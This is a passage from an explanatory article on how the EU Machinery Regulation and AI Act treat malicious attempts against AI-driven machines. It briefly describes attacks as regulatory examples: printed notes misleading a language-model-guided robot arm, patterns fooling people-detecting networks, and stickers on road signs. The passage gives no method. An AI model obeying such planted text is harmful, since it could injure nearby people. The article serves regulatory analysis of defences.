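The last row follows from the definition of a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. If the stopped robot only delays deliveries, the maker has no duty under these requirements to prevent the trick. The regulation generally treats stopping as safe. For example, protective devices must either stay fully effective or give a stop command. That assumption suits a warehouse robot much better than a car on a motorway.

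Another rule could help against attacks that use written signs. It covers control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour or logic that can work with varying autonomy, and it forbids them to make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. If a robot arm guided by a language model falls under this rule, the arm must stay within its permitted area however the model interprets a printed note. A separate position monitor could enforce this limit without processing any text. It would not stop a dangerous movement within the area, so the maker would also have to keep people out or detect them.

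### What a maker has to foresee

The regulation defines reasonably foreseeable misuse but not a reasonably foreseeable malicious attempt. Such misuse is use not intended in the instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Someone who projects a pattern at a robot isn't using it in the ordinary sense, but whether their behaviour is readily predictable still offers a rough test of whether the attempt is reasonably foreseeable.

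By that test, a maker should expect people to put boxes in front of a mobile robot, since people have repeatedly used traffic cones in much the same way against robotaxis. A printed note is also easy to foresee because it costs almost nothing. A roadside laser that tracks a moving lidar is harder to foresee because building one took a specialised research team, but it may become foreseeable once someone publishes a design that others can copy.

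The regulation doesn't say when an attempt has to be foreseeable. Each machine must comply when it first goes on the market, so a maker that continues production after researchers publish an attack should presumably consider that attack for new machines. The position is less clear for machines already sold. A maker that has reason to believe a machine does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, but the maker could argue that the machine did comply because nobody could have foreseen the attack at the time. Even if a machine meets every requirement, national authorities must act if it still presents a risk, by requiring the maker to remove the risk or to withdraw or recall the machine.

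Several other provisions limit the duty. Control systems must withstand malicious attempts only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and according to the preamble, measures should be proportionate. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet in full, the maker must get as close as possible. Without this allowance, makers would struggle to sell any machine that relies on a neural network to detect people, because no network resists every possible pattern.

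The manufacturer must base its measures on a risk assessment that combines the severity of an injury with its probability. The probability of a deliberate act is as hard to estimate here as in the car industry's methods, and the regulation's general principles provide no separate way to estimate it.

Under the regulation, the maker must first try to design the hazard out. It may then add protective measures for what remains, and may rely on warnings only after that. If stripes can confuse a warehouse robot's stereo camera, the maker might start by choosing a different sensor or limiting the robot's speed, and then add a bumper that stops the robot on contact. A warning in the manual to avoid striped walls would not be enough if the maker could reasonably have done more, and it would not stop someone from putting up stripes on purpose.

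### Who checks a machine, and with what evidence

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. An independent organisation called a notified body must take part in assessing some categories, because the EU considers their risks serious.

| Machine or component | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Safety component with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning | The maker with a notified body |
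| Machine with such a system built in | The maker with a notified body, for that system only |
| Protective device that detects people, or logic unit for safety functions | The maker alone if it follows EU-recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise with a notified body |
| Machine in no listed category | The maker alone |

Which rules apply depends largely on the meaning of "self-evolving". A network that continues to learn after sale clearly qualifies. A maker might argue that a network it trained once and then froze does not, because its behaviour no longer changes. If that argument succeeds, a camera that uses a frozen network to detect people could fall into the third row, and the maker could avoid an independent assessment by following suitable standards. Yet an attacker can deceive a frozen network just as well, and can practise on it knowing that it will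 not change.

Suitable standards may not exist yet. *prEN 50742* (2025), a draft listed by the Estonian standards body EVS, addresses protection against corruption, including malicious acts by third parties. It covers hardware that can transmit signals or data, as well as software and data, if they could influence safety. A camera transmits data, so the draft may apply to it, but the listed scope does not mention misleading objects in the surroundings.

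Before selling a machine, the maker has to prepare technical documentation, declare that the machine complies and attach the CE mark. The maker must keep the documentation for at least ten years. Authorities can demand the source code or programming logic in that documentation if they need it to check compliance. EU countries set the penalties for makers and other companies that break the rules, and these may include criminal penalties for serious infringements.

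The machine's own records also count as evidence. One log covers interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and the maker must enable it for five years after each upload. An attack with a pattern of light would leave nothing unusual in this log. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record data on how their safety software reaches decisions and keep the data for a year. This second record would be more useful because it might show that a robot calculated the wrong distance just before it hit someone. Both records exist only to show compliance to an authority that asks for them, so the regulation gives an injured worker no direct right to see them.

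### Requests for a delay

In January 2026, several machinery industry associations signed CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), urging the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, has the same date. The associations argued that a common date would avoid duplicated work and give companies, especially small ones, time to hire or train experts.

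The start date still seems to be 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French analysis of the changes made in July, gives that date, as does a committee paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, a Spanish trade press article from 3 November, gives the same date for the duties to identify safety software and record interventions in it.

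Machines that lawfully went on the market under the old Machinery Directive before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale. A dealer could therefore sell a robot from old stock in February 2027 even though its maker never had to consider the new requirement on malicious third parties.

### The AI Act and adversarial inputs

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. As adopted in 2024, it calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err, such as the stickers and altered signs that researchers use against neural networks. An attacker can use these inputs without breaking into the system.

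The article does not apply directly to machinery or cars. The Act sorts product laws into two groups. AI in products covered by the first group has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Almost none of those requirements apply to AI in products covered by the second group, whose laws are supposed to adopt equivalents. The car-approval law is in the second group. Machinery law was in the first until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to the second on 27 July 2026, mainly to avoid overlapping rules.

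The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including Article 15. They must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, legal protection against attacks will depend mainly on the Machinery Regulation's more general wording on malicious attempts.

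Even then, the new requirements will not cover all AI in machines. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine needs a third-party assessment. The July amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. According to the preamble, AI intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance has no safety function.

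A network that stops a robot when it detects a person has a safety function. A network that plans the robot's route might not, in which case it would count only under the second half of the definition, which refers to "failure" and "malfunction". A planner that can steer a robot into someone when deceived can usually do the same when it breaks, so it should rarely matter that these words seem to leave out a planner that works as designed and follows a misleading sign. The condition about third-party assessment is likely to exclude more systems, because makers assess many machines themselves.

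The maker of AI that qualifies should need only one assessment, under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission also has to carry over the AI Act's rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Monitoring after sale could be particularly useful against attacks made through a machine's surroundings, because a maker may learn of a new deceptive pattern only when researchers publish it or someone uses it.

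The commitment is weaker for other kinds of transport. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components in civil aviation, but the July amendment sets no deadline for this. According to the preamble, all the laws in the second group are expected to incorporate equivalents of the Act's main requirements "in due course". Until the car-approval rules do so, Article 15 does not directly protect a passenger from someone who puts a deceptive sticker on a road sign.
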